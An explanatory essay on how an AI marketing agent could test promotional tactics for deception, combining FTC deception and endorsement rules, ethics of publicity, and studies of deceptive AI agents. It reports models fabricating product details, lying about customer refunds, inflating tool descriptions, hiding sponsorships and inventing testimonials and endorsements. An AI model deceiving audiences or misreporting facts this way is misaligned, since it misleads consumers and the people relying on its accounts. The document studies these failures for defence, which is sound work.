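# How an AI marketing agent could test its own tactics for deception before acting

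## What is the agent deciding, and what makes a promotional tactic deceptive?

An AI marketing agent is an AI system that plans and carries out promotion for someone with little step-by-step direction. It writes posts and emails, buys adverts, opens and runs accounts, and chooses among these methods itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from "copilots", which produce content on request, to "autopilots", which take an open-ended goal, make a plan and act on it through outside tools. Kolt's example of such a goal, borrowed from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use or when it should ask the user for consent.

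Everyday marketing assignments are smaller but just as open. Suppose a company with a new budgeting app tells its agent to "get our app noticed this month". The agent could pitch the story to a journalist, buy search adverts, ask existing users for reviews, or send free subscriptions to people who run personal-finance channels. It could publish a comparison page that includes only categories in which the app wins. It could also answer forum questions from an account that doesn't disclose its link to the company, buy followers, pay for bad reviews of a rival, or write testimonials from invented customers. Any of these might get the app noticed, and the instruction doesn't rule any of them out.

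The company is the principal. The term comes from the law of agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The audience is everyone whose decisions the tactic may affect, including people who might install the app, the journalist, the other members of the forum, and an investor who looks at the follower count.

A marketing agent can harm its audience while loyally serving its principal. If forty people install the app only because they think a delighted stranger recommended it, the false belief that harms them also gains the company forty installs. Economists who study principals and agents have mostly worried about a different problem, agents who serve themselves at the principal's expense.

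The two interests sometimes coincide. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive trade practices, observed in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) that sellers of inexpensive, frequently bought goods that buyers can easily judge have little incentive to misrepresent them, because they want repeat custom. An order to get noticed within a month removes much of this reason to be honest, because the agent gets its result before disappointed users leave.

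### The three elements of deception

The 1983 statement is also the standard American account of what deception is. It is a letter to a congressional committee in which the FTC drew together the principles of its decided cases. Two commissioners dissented, and the letter sets out enforcement policy rather than new law, but the agency has kept to it: the FTC (2016) restated the same test when it dealt with adverts whose format misleads people. Deception has three elements:

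1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The people it is likely to mislead are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The first element requires only that a tactic be likely to mislead. The FTC does not need to find anyone who was deceived, so the element suits a check that an agent runs before it sends anything. It also covers more than false statements. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965) that a seller deceives television viewers by letting them think an undisclosed mock-up is a real test of a product. A "live demo" of the budgeting app that is actually an animation would be a close modern equivalent.

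Omissions are harder to judge, because a seller need not volunteer everything that would help a buyer. An omission is deceptive when it leaves buyers with a reasonable expectation that is false. The FTC gives the example of a late-model used car on sale at close to list price. Some buyers will assume that the car hasn't been used in a way that seriously reduces its value, so silence about such use may mislead them. By the same reasoning, the agent need not mention that a rival app is cheaper, but if people would expect a budgeting app to connect to a bank, it does need to mention that the "free" app charges a monthly fee for that connection.

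Under the reasonable-consumer element, a claim is not deceptive merely because someone might misread it. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio who sells it does not deceive them. A material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one.

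Who counts as a reasonable person also depends on the audience. The FTC judges a cure marketed to the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and a drug advert for doctors by what doctors know. This matters for software that can target readers individually. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) describe a marketer who finds people with high cholesterol who can't read English, sends them an advert in their own language, and discloses the typical results in English. The disclosure fails because it is judged from the perspective of the people the marketer targeted.

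Materiality is the element an agent could most easily dismiss, by reasoning that the app is good and users will be happy with it whoever recommended it. The FTC rules out that argument because it does not ask whether consumers' preference for one product over another is objectively justified. It presumes that express claims are material, along with information about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost. It also treats materiality and injury as the same concept, since consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

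A tactic is deceptive if, by statement or omission, it is likely to give a reasonable member of the audience a false belief that matters to their decision. A tactic here means one planned promotional action, or a set of actions that work only together. This definition is slightly wider than the FTC's because it covers journalists and investors as well as consumers. The FTC does look beyond consumers in some cases. Its endorsement guides treat buying fake followers as deceptive when the buyer uses them to impress clients, investors, partners or employees.

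### Effects or intentions

Philosophers usually define deception more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike the FTC's standard, this requires that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief and that the other person come to hold it. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that Steffi has inadvertently deceived him, while many others would say she has only misled him.

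Intention is a poor starting point for judging whether software deceives. Suppose the agent writes "trusted by 12,000 households" because adverts often contain such lines, and nobody has counted the households. There is no agreed way to tell whether the agent believed the figure was false, or believed anything about it. The nearest human case in the philosophical literature is Michael, who has no view on whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and turns out to be wrong. Some philosophers have loosened the definition of deception to include him, but they still require that he meant to persuade her. A standard based on effects does not depend on a theory of machine minds. A checker needs only the message, the people who will read it and the facts, all of which are available before the agent acts.

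A message can also be deceptive when the agent has no reason to know that it is. In another example from the FTC guides, a dermatologist asks a drug company for the evidence behind an acne treatment, sees a study with no apparent flaws, and calls the treatment "clinically proven". The company has held back a larger and better study that found no significant improvement. The dermatologist has no reason to know this and is not liable, but the claim is still deceptive and the company is liable for it. An AI marketing agent that works only from the files its principal chose to share is in much the same position as the dermatologist.

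The effects standard has drawbacks. It counts honest mistakes as deceptive, so "deceptive" here describes the tactic and does not accuse anyone. It also requires predicting what people will believe, which even the regulator can fail to do. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

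Intention is still good evidence of deception. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it, and it infers materiality when there is evidence that the seller meant to imply the claim. An agent that plans in writing may supply that evidence itself, since a line such as "readers will assume this is a real customer" would make the intent hard to dispute.

However, in July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comment on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that distort their answers. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), it applies the usual three-part test but adds that hallucinations (false outputs caused by technical limits rather than design choices) do not by themselves raise a concern under the FTC Act. That looks like a partial return to considering intent. But the proposal is mainly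 about what AI companies lead their own users to expect, and an advertiser would be taking a risk by relying on it to excuse a hallucinated claim in an advert.

### Persuasion, manipulation and nuisance

Most promotion is honest persuasion. The FTC generally leaves alone claims about taste or feel, opinions whose source and limits the audience understands, and puffery, meaning boasts that nobody takes seriously, such as "The calmest way to look at your bank balance." But it rejected a seller's defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because among the seller's other inflated claims the phrase would make buyers more willing to believe that the antenna was better than its rivals. An opinion must also be honestly held, which is a problem when software writes "I love this app" in the voice of a user.

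Manipulation has no settled definition, but it usually means influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose the agent sends a true, clearly signed message about overdraft fees at two in the morning to people it has identified as anxious about rent. This could be manipulative even if no reader comes to believe anything false. Conversely, causing a false belief may not count as deception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in English vampires. This gives Ben a false belief, but on several accounts it does not deceive him, because deceiving means supplying misleading evidence. Some tactics are both manipulative and deceptive, such as a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads.

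Five thousand unwanted emails, each honest about its sender and purpose, are a nuisance. They take up people's time and attention and may break the law on spam, but they do not deceive. The same emails would be deceptive if they had the subject line "Re: your account". The FTC similarly found against sales representatives who misstated the purpose of their first contact with customers, holding that such an opening can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying.

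A test for deception therefore will not catch everything wrong with a tactic. American law covers some of the other problems under a separate category, unfair practices, and an agent would need other checks for manipulation and spam.

### The decision and its four outcomes

The decision takes three inputs. The first is the full planned action: the wording, the account that will post it, the recipients, the timing, and any companion actions it depends on. Companion actions matter because twenty forum replies that each look harmless may together give a false picture of popularity. The second is the context, meaning who will see the message and what they will assume in that setting. The third is the evidence the agent holds, such as usage logs, test results and verbatim quotes from real customers.

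The procedure has four possible outputs: proceed, change, ask and refuse. The press pitch can proceed if its facts check out. A forum reply that gives good advice but hides the company's involvement needs a change, and the changed version goes through the procedure again from the start. If the agent finds "12,000 households" in an old slide deck with nothing to support it, the agent should stop and ask, because someone at the company may know where the number came from. Passing the decision to a human before acting is called escalation. The agent should refuse to use the invented testimonials, because no fact the company could supply would make those customers real. (A separate US rule bans fake reviews outright.) After refusing a tactic, the agent continues the assignment with its other options.

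### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Any such procedure will sometimes pass a deceptive tactic (a miss, or false negative) and sometimes flag an honest one (a false alarm, or false positive). For counting these errors, "proceed" is a pass and the other three outputs are flags.

The reliability of a flag or a pass depends on the base rate, the share of all planned tactics that are deceptive. In a hypothetical example, an agent checks 1,000 planned tactics with a test that misses 10% of deceptive tactics and flags 5% of honest ones.

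| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive tactics planned | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Caught | 18 | 90 | 360 |
| Misses | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 49 | 45 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 67% | 92% |
| Share of passed tactics that are deceptive | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The test is identical in all three columns. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]. At a base rate of 2%, this is 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flagged tactics are honest. A manager who looked only at the flags would conclude that the test was useless, although it had caught 18 of the 20 deceptive tactics. At a base rate of 40%, flags are much more reliable, but about one in fifteen of the tactics that pass is deceptive.

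False alarms cause the principal delay and lost publicity, which it notices at once. Misses harm the audience instead, and usually nobody tells the principal about them. A company that adjusts the test in response to complaints from its own marketing staff will therefore tend to loosen it.

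## Why would a marketing agent deceive when nobody told it to?

Researchers have recorded language models, the text-generating systems that run these agents, producing misleading promotion when nobody had told them to mislead anyone. Training can reward text that sells whether or not it is true, and an assignment can make a false statement useful. An agent can also make a mistake that grows each time the agent repeats it.

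### Selection for what sells

Suppose that 2% of the pitches an agent drafts contain an invented product detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time because the detail is attractive. The agent drafts pitches in pairs and keeps the winner of each pair. If a share *p* of drafts is false, and a false pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*, the false share among the winners is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*, which here is 2.4%. If each new set of drafts imitates the last winners, the false share reaches about 11% after ten rounds, even though nobody decides to deceive at any step. This can happen without retraining a model, because a company that runs adverts against each other and keeps whichever gets more clicks is selecting in the same way.

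El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this effect by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers. The models wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for electronic goods from real Amazon descriptions, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different biographies, read two pitches at a time, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

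El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the losing pitch. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches, so it can learn which details appealed to them.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that Llama, after rejection fine-tuning, won 56.3% of its contests against its untrained self, where 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% belongs to Llama after text feedback. It is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The results for each combination are:

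| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Pitches flagged, before and after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | 39.6% |

The evidence that deception increased sales is weaker than the headline result suggests. Each percentage averages three runs of the deception check, and two of Llama's three runs gave exactly 2.54% both before and after text feedback. Qwen's flagged share rose much further, but its sales hardly changed, so some of that rise may come from fine-tuning itself. Comparing Qwen with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help show how much.

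A second version of the experiment, which described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, gives firmer support. In this version, Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1% of its contests, and the share of its pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every run after training had a higher flagged share than every run before it. Across both versions, flagged pitches increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, although in four of them the rise was smaller than the variation between runs.

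To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each pitch with its product description and asked whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. This is an odd question for an advert, which can misdescribe a product without recommending any conduct, but human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's answers on 18 of 20 sales pitches. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

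All the models had an instruction to write the pitch "while staying true to the provided description", which evidently did not prevent misrepresentation. But because the models had this instruction both before and after training, the results don't show how much worse they would have been without it.

El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The gain in appeal carried over to human readers, but this result does not show that the false details caused it. The simulated customers could not open the parcel, return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might weaken the effect. Their models wrote only one paragraph at a time and chose no tactics, so the experiment can't show whether an agent under the same pressure would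 learn to open fake accounts.

### Incentives in the assignment

A model can also deceive without any such training if the task gives it a reason to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. The neutral version sets out ordinary requirements. The induced version keeps the same facts, tools and materials but adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. For example, the agent might be replaced if it misses a deadline, or a system might check only that a form has its attachments.

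The researchers counted behaviour as deceptive if it misrepresented facts the agent had been given, such as claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file did not exist. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged the results, and it agreed with human volunteers in 97% of a sample of 100. Averaged over the nine models, deception rose from about 10% on the neutral version to 51% on the other in tasks where the agent used tools and reported the results, from 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks with many steps. Grok 4.5 went from 3% to over 99% in the long tasks, so its good behaviour on the neutral version was a poor guide to its behaviour on the other.

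In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tasks with an incentive alone but in only 19.3% with all four conditions present, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combination makes the manipulation obvious. They tested only one model and one order of adding conditions, but the finding is a concern for marketing because "get our app noticed this month" looks like an ordinary business goal and gives a model little reason to become suspicious.

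These rates don't show how often marketing agents deceive, because the researchers wrote the induced versions to tempt the models, and most of the tasks involve agents misleading the people they work for rather than an outside audience.

A model that makes a false statement may not know it is false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing what the model knows first. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases about matters such as refunds, deposits and cancelled subscriptions. In 64 of them, the written policy entitles the customer to what they ask for. Before the conversation starts, the model sees the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. Only cases that it answers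 correctly count towards its deception rate. The model then talks to a simulated customer with a private business objective, such as keeping the money in-house, that never mentions lying.

Without instructions to deceive, the eighteen models made false claims in about 24% of scored cases on average, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to about 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers told the models to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%. How often a model lied when instructed poorly predicted how often it lied unprompted. With a distrustful customer, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 87.5% of cases when told to, but in only 9.4% when not.

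In these cases, the model had given the right answer minutes earlier, when nobody stood to gain from the wrong one, so ignorance can't explain a false denial. However, the cases involve keeping a customer's money rather than winning new customers, and each rate is based on at most 64 conversations with a simulated customer.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary marketing. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store, and ran each one in advance to find out which facts it could return. They then gave each tool a seller agent, which saw one real output from its own tool, every competitor's description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. The agent was told to get its tool selected more often, and could rewrite the tool's description or leave it alone. The prompt did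 not mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were also AI agents, and they chose from the descriptions alone.

Over nineteen rounds of rewriting, sellers on all five tested models claimed that their tools returned more kinds of data, including kinds that the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy by counting claims that the tool could not fulfil for most products or accounts. They also counted claims that went beyond the sample output the seller had been shown, which they treat as a measure of honesty. By the end, Amazon descriptions from sellers on Gemini 3.8 Flash contained an average of 4.7 claims that went beyond the sample output. For the other four models the average was at most 0.8, close to the 0.5 in the descriptions that the human vendors had written.

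With those four models, buyers did about as well as before, and often slightly better, because longer feature lists helped them identify the good tools. Competition to be chosen is therefore not harmful in itself. The Gemini sellers, however, copied the most popular descriptions until the listings were nearly indistinguishable. Buyers then mostly took whichever tool was listed first, and their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to chance. One tool, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the questions but won customers because its listing described it as a product scraper.

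Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild, while telling them that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse. The effect of the added sentence looks more encouraging than El and Zou's result, perhaps because "claim only the fields your tool returns" is easier to follow than a general request to stay true to a description. But Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which merchant agents invented product attributes despite instructions to be honest.

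A model can mislead without making any false statement, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They set up a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged but did not strictly require it to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, which is poor service but not necessarily deception.

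In a follow-up, the traveller asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models still mentioned a sponsored alternative, and the researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Some also left out the price or described the sponsored option more favourably. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of recommending the more expensive flight, 28%, and almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of cases. A company that tested it only for false claims or pushy language would have found little wrong.

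Whether this silence is deceptive under the FTC's rule on omissions depends on whether travellers expect a booking assistant's suggestions to be impartial. Wu and colleagues did not ask any travellers about this.

### Errors that grow with repetition

In the experiments so far, researchers built the temptation into the training or the task. The AI Village is a less controlled setting, where AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models promoted their own projects by email. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

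One of the goals was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and the Claude agents wrote to charities about it. Only Heifer International answered. One of its representatives replied to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both said no.

Opus 4.1 understood its refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined but had engaged with the email, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Nothing in the reply supported that. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", the marketing term for evidence that other people approve of something.

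The claim grew as the agents used it in their emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that a senior director there had tested it. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another AI agent had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more charities were joining. Opus 4.1 at first combined its correct knowledge of the refusal with Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof. Dozens of emails later, it described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

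Tekofsky looked for a point where an agent had decided to lie and did not find one. Opus 4.1's memory notes, which the system included in all the model's prompts, contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof, with nothing to reconcile them. The project had run sixteen models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not caught any of them stating an intention to lie and then lying.

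Repetition makes this kind of growth likely even if each email is nearly accurate. Suppose an agent writes each new email from the previous one instead of from the original reply, and has a 5% chance of slightly embellishing the story each time. After 50 emails, the chance of at least one embellishment is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Nothing removes the embellishment, because the agent never goes back to the original reply.

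Misremembering does not explain everything in the Village. The agents also promoted a daily puzzle game, without having misread a refusal first, and after the first five or ten emails, most contained false claims. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Opus 4.1 said that many teachers were. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers and testimonials from people who did not exist. Its recorded reasoning for the numbers was just "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which could appear in any honest marketing plan. The testimonials can't have been misremembered, because nobody gave any. The errors also all favoured the product, whereas ordinary forgetfulness would presumably have left out some good news too. Most likely, the agents were filling in what a persuasive email usually contains without checking whether they had the facts to put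 there.

This is one observer's account of a few agents, with no control group. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent only seven emails but showed the same pattern, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. The operators have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

### What a check has to catch

The Village agents produced fake testimonials and a fictional global deployment without writing down any intention to mislead. A check for deception must therefore work even when the agent's plans show no sign of bad intent.

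The test also has to catch an agent that is sincerely wrong. If asked whether Heifer had validated the tool, Opus 4.1 might have answered yes, because its own notes contained that claim. The claim has to be checked against Heifer's actual reply, since a summary may already contain the error. The neutral question in KnownLieBench works for a different failure, in which the model knows the truth and states it when it has no incentive to lie.

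Even the original evidence can be too limited to show that a claim is misleading. A seller in the tool market might truthfully report that its sample output includes a product's rating, even though the tool fails to return ratings for most products. The claim would match the sample, and only running the tool on more products would reveal the problem. A check of the flight assistants' factual statements would also miss that they left out the reason for their recommendation.

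The base rate of deceptive tactics can also depend on the work the agent is given. A company may measure a low rate on routine work, then give the agent a launch target that raises it. A larger share of the tactics that pass the check would then be deceptive, even though neither the agent nor the check had changed.

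## Would the audience judge the message differently if it knew who sent it and why?

The informed-audience test is meant to catch omissions such as the flight-booking assistants' silence about sponsorship. The agent compares how people would judge a message as it stands with how they would judge it if they knew who sent it and why. The agent's intentions don't affect the result.

### Running the test

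Suppose someone on a personal-finance forum asks how to budget on an irregular income. The budgeting app's agent drafts a reply advising them to put a month's rent in a separate account first, and adds that the app is the best tool for managing the rest. The agent would test the reply as follows:

1. **Name the audience.** Forum regulars will read the reply, and so will newcomers and people who find the thread through a search engine a year later.
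2. **List what they will assume.** Most will probably take the writer for another member who has no stake in the app and is answering to be helpful.
3. **List the facts.** The company's software wrote the reply, the company gains from each install, and the purpose is to get the app noticed this month.
4. **Attach the facts to the message.** The agent imagines the same reply beginning "Posted by the AI marketing agent of the company that makes this app".
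5. **Compare the two judgements.** The agent estimates how many readers would now trust the recommendation less, look at other apps or decide not to install this one.
6. **Act on the difference.** If few readers would change their judgement, the reply goes on to the other checks. Otherwise the agent discloses the facts, changes the message or drops the tactic.

Here, readers who knew the sender and purpose would still accept the advice about rent, because they can judge it for themselves. They would find the recommendation much less persuasive. The agent could add the disclosure or post only the advice. Posting only the advice is honest unless the agent is building up a trusted account to promote the app from later, in which case that purpose belongs in the list of facts.

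The agent has to consider how a reader who hasn't decided yet would judge the message if they knew who sent it and why. Someone who has already installed an app and likes it may not mind learning who recommended it, but that doesn't show that the recommendation was honest.

If a share *u* of the audience doesn't know about the connection, and a share *r* of those people would judge the message differently if they did, then the message misleads *u* × *r* of the audience about something that matters to them. If *u* is 40% and *r* is 50%, that is one reader in five. A clearly labelled search advert misleads almost no one about the connection, even if every reader distrusts adverts, because *u* is close to zero.

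### The legal form

Section 255.5 of the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides applies a version of this test to ties between a seller and someone who recommends its product. A tie must be disclosed "clearly and conspicuously" if it might materially affect the weight or credibility people give the recommendation and the audience does not reasonably expect it. Such a tie, called a material connection, can be a payment, a job, a family relationship, a free product or the chance of appearing on television.

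Because both conditions must hold, the same payment can need disclosure in one place and not in another, as these examples from the guides show:

| Connection | Where the audience meets it | Disclosure needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A film star earns $1 million for praising the taste of a food | Television commercial | No |
| A physician earns a reasonable fee for praising an anti-snoring product | Television advert | No |
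| The physician earns a percentage of sales | Television advert | Yes |
| The physician earns a fee for a post about the product | Social media | Yes |
| A sponsor pays a podcast host | Obvious commercial near the start of the podcast | No |
| An employee of a robot maker praises its new products | Online discussion board | Yes |

The duty to disclose an endorser's connection to the seller begins when "a significant minority" of the audience does not understand or expect it. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), published with the agency's answers to public comments, gives no exact percentage. It does note that when deciding what claim an advert conveys, the agency has accepted 10% of viewers or even fewer as enough. An agent that wants a working threshold could reasonably start at 10%, although the FTC has not adopted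 that figure for disclosure.

One consumer group wanted sellers to disclose every connection. The FTC replied that the law doesn't allow such a requirement, because people who already expect a connection aren't deceived when it isn't disclosed. It also acknowledged that finding out what an audience expects may take empirical testing, and that the result might hold only for one endorser or a narrow set of circumstances. Another commenter asked the FTC to make sellers prove that their audience knew about the connection, but the FTC said it could not shift the burden of proof that way. That rule concerns lawsuits, so an agent deciding whether to post has no reason to go ahead just because it lacks evidence that anyone would be surprised.

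A disclosure must tell people enough to judge how much the connection matters, though it need not give every detail, such as the amount of a payment. The FTC defines "clear and conspicuous" as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure must take the same form as the recommendation, whether spoken or visual. Online, it must be unavoidable. Nothing else in the message may contradict it.

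For some tactics, no disclosure is enough. In one of the FTC's examples, a website ranks headphones and accepts money for higher positions. A notice that it receives payments from manufacturers would be inadequate, because visitors would still think the list was ranked by quality when the payments determine the order. A site that earns commission on links but doesn't let this affect its rankings can disclose the commission. An agent can ask what the audience would still believe after reading the disclosure. If that belief is false, the agent has to change the tactic or drop it.

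Section 255.5 is narrower than the informed-audience test. It covers only endorsements, meaning promotional messages that people are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser. It concerns ties to the seller, so it doesn't address whether a human or a machine wrote the message. The guides are advice about how the FTC interprets the law, so breaking one is not in itself an offence.

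### Publicity in ethics

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the principle behind them, is incompatible with being made public. If announcing a plan would defeat it because everyone would oppose it, the plan depends on their ignorance. Kant was writing about law and relations between states, but his test also fits the forum reply, because the principle "recommend our app while appearing to have no interest in it" stops working as soon as the company announces it.

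Kant thought that the test could show that a plan is unjust but not that it is just, since someone with overwhelming power may have no need to hide anything. A dominant seller could announce a misleading pricing scheme and lose few customers because they have nowhere else to go.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed with the principle itself. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that on utilitarian principles it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He recognised that most people would find this paradoxical, and he concluded that utilitarians would have reason to keep the doctrine itself fairly quiet. An AI marketing agent could argue similarly that the app is good, the reader will benefit, and one undisclosed recommendation won't damage anyone's trust in forums. This argument is hard to refute for a single post, but it is much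 weaker for software, because an agent that finds it convincing once will find it convincing in every similar thread, as will every other agent running on the same model. Undisclosed recommendations then become a general practice, and their effect on trust is no longer negligible.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok turned the principle of publicity into a three-step test for anyone considering a lie. They should first look for an honest alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against lying, and then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons. She didn't think consulting one's own conscience was enough, because liars are biased judges of their own excuses and tend to overlook how the lie looks to the person deceived. Asking friends or colleagues is better, but they may share the bias. The most demanding version consults people of all allegiances, including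 those who might be deceived. For a marketing agent, imagining a reader is like consulting its conscience, asking another copy of the same model is like asking a friendly colleague, and asking a sample of real forum members is like consulting Bok's public.

Sherry Baker and David Martinson applied similar ideas to advertising and public relations in *The TARES Test* (2001). TARES stands for the truthfulness of the message, the authenticity of the persuader, respect for the person persuaded, the equity of the appeal, and social responsibility. The informed-audience test mostly covers authenticity and equity, meaning whether persuaders are open about where they stand and whether they exploit what the audience doesn't know. A message can meet both standards and still be untruthful. TARES is a set of questions with no threshold and no rule for combining the answers, so two conscientious professionals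 could apply it and disagree.

### Principals who stay out of sight

Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists usually think about an agent and its user, while agency law also accounts for the third party who deals with the agent. That person needs to know who they are really dealing with to decide whether to deal at all.

American law nevertheless lets an agent make a contract without revealing that there is a principal, but the third party can then treat the agent as the principal and sue it for payment. This gives human agents a reason to disclose, but it has no effect on software, which has no money and can't be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) adds a rule that closely resembles the informed-audience test. The third party may cancel the contract if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and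 the agent or principal had notice that the third party would not have dealt with that principal. For example, a landowner who has refused to sell to a particular developer could use this rule to cancel a sale to the developer's agent if the agent claimed to be buying for himself.

Riedl and Desai think payment systems will reveal most of what a seller needs to know about a buyer's AI agent, since a purchase requires an account and a card. They note that these safeguards don't apply to promises and negotiations before the transaction. Nearly all marketing happens at that stage. AI developers usually treat honesty as a matter of whether what a model says is accurate. Riedl and Desai argue that it should also include disclosing whom the model represents.

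Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It also expects Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it is not working for. The disclosure rule is close to Kant's idea, but it relies on the agent's own reaction, so an agent that is sincerely wrong, as Claude Opus 4.1 may have been about Heifer's response to its tool, could easily pass.

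OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version, since revised, bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. A marketing agent usually pursues its principal's agenda, and the people it steers are not its users, so it could follow that wording and still post the undisclosed forum reply. Riedl and Desai describe an example from the same version in which an assistant representing a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about the seller's own. A customer on the seller's website would expect that, but a customer who believed the assistant was shopping on their behalf would not.

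### When the audience found out

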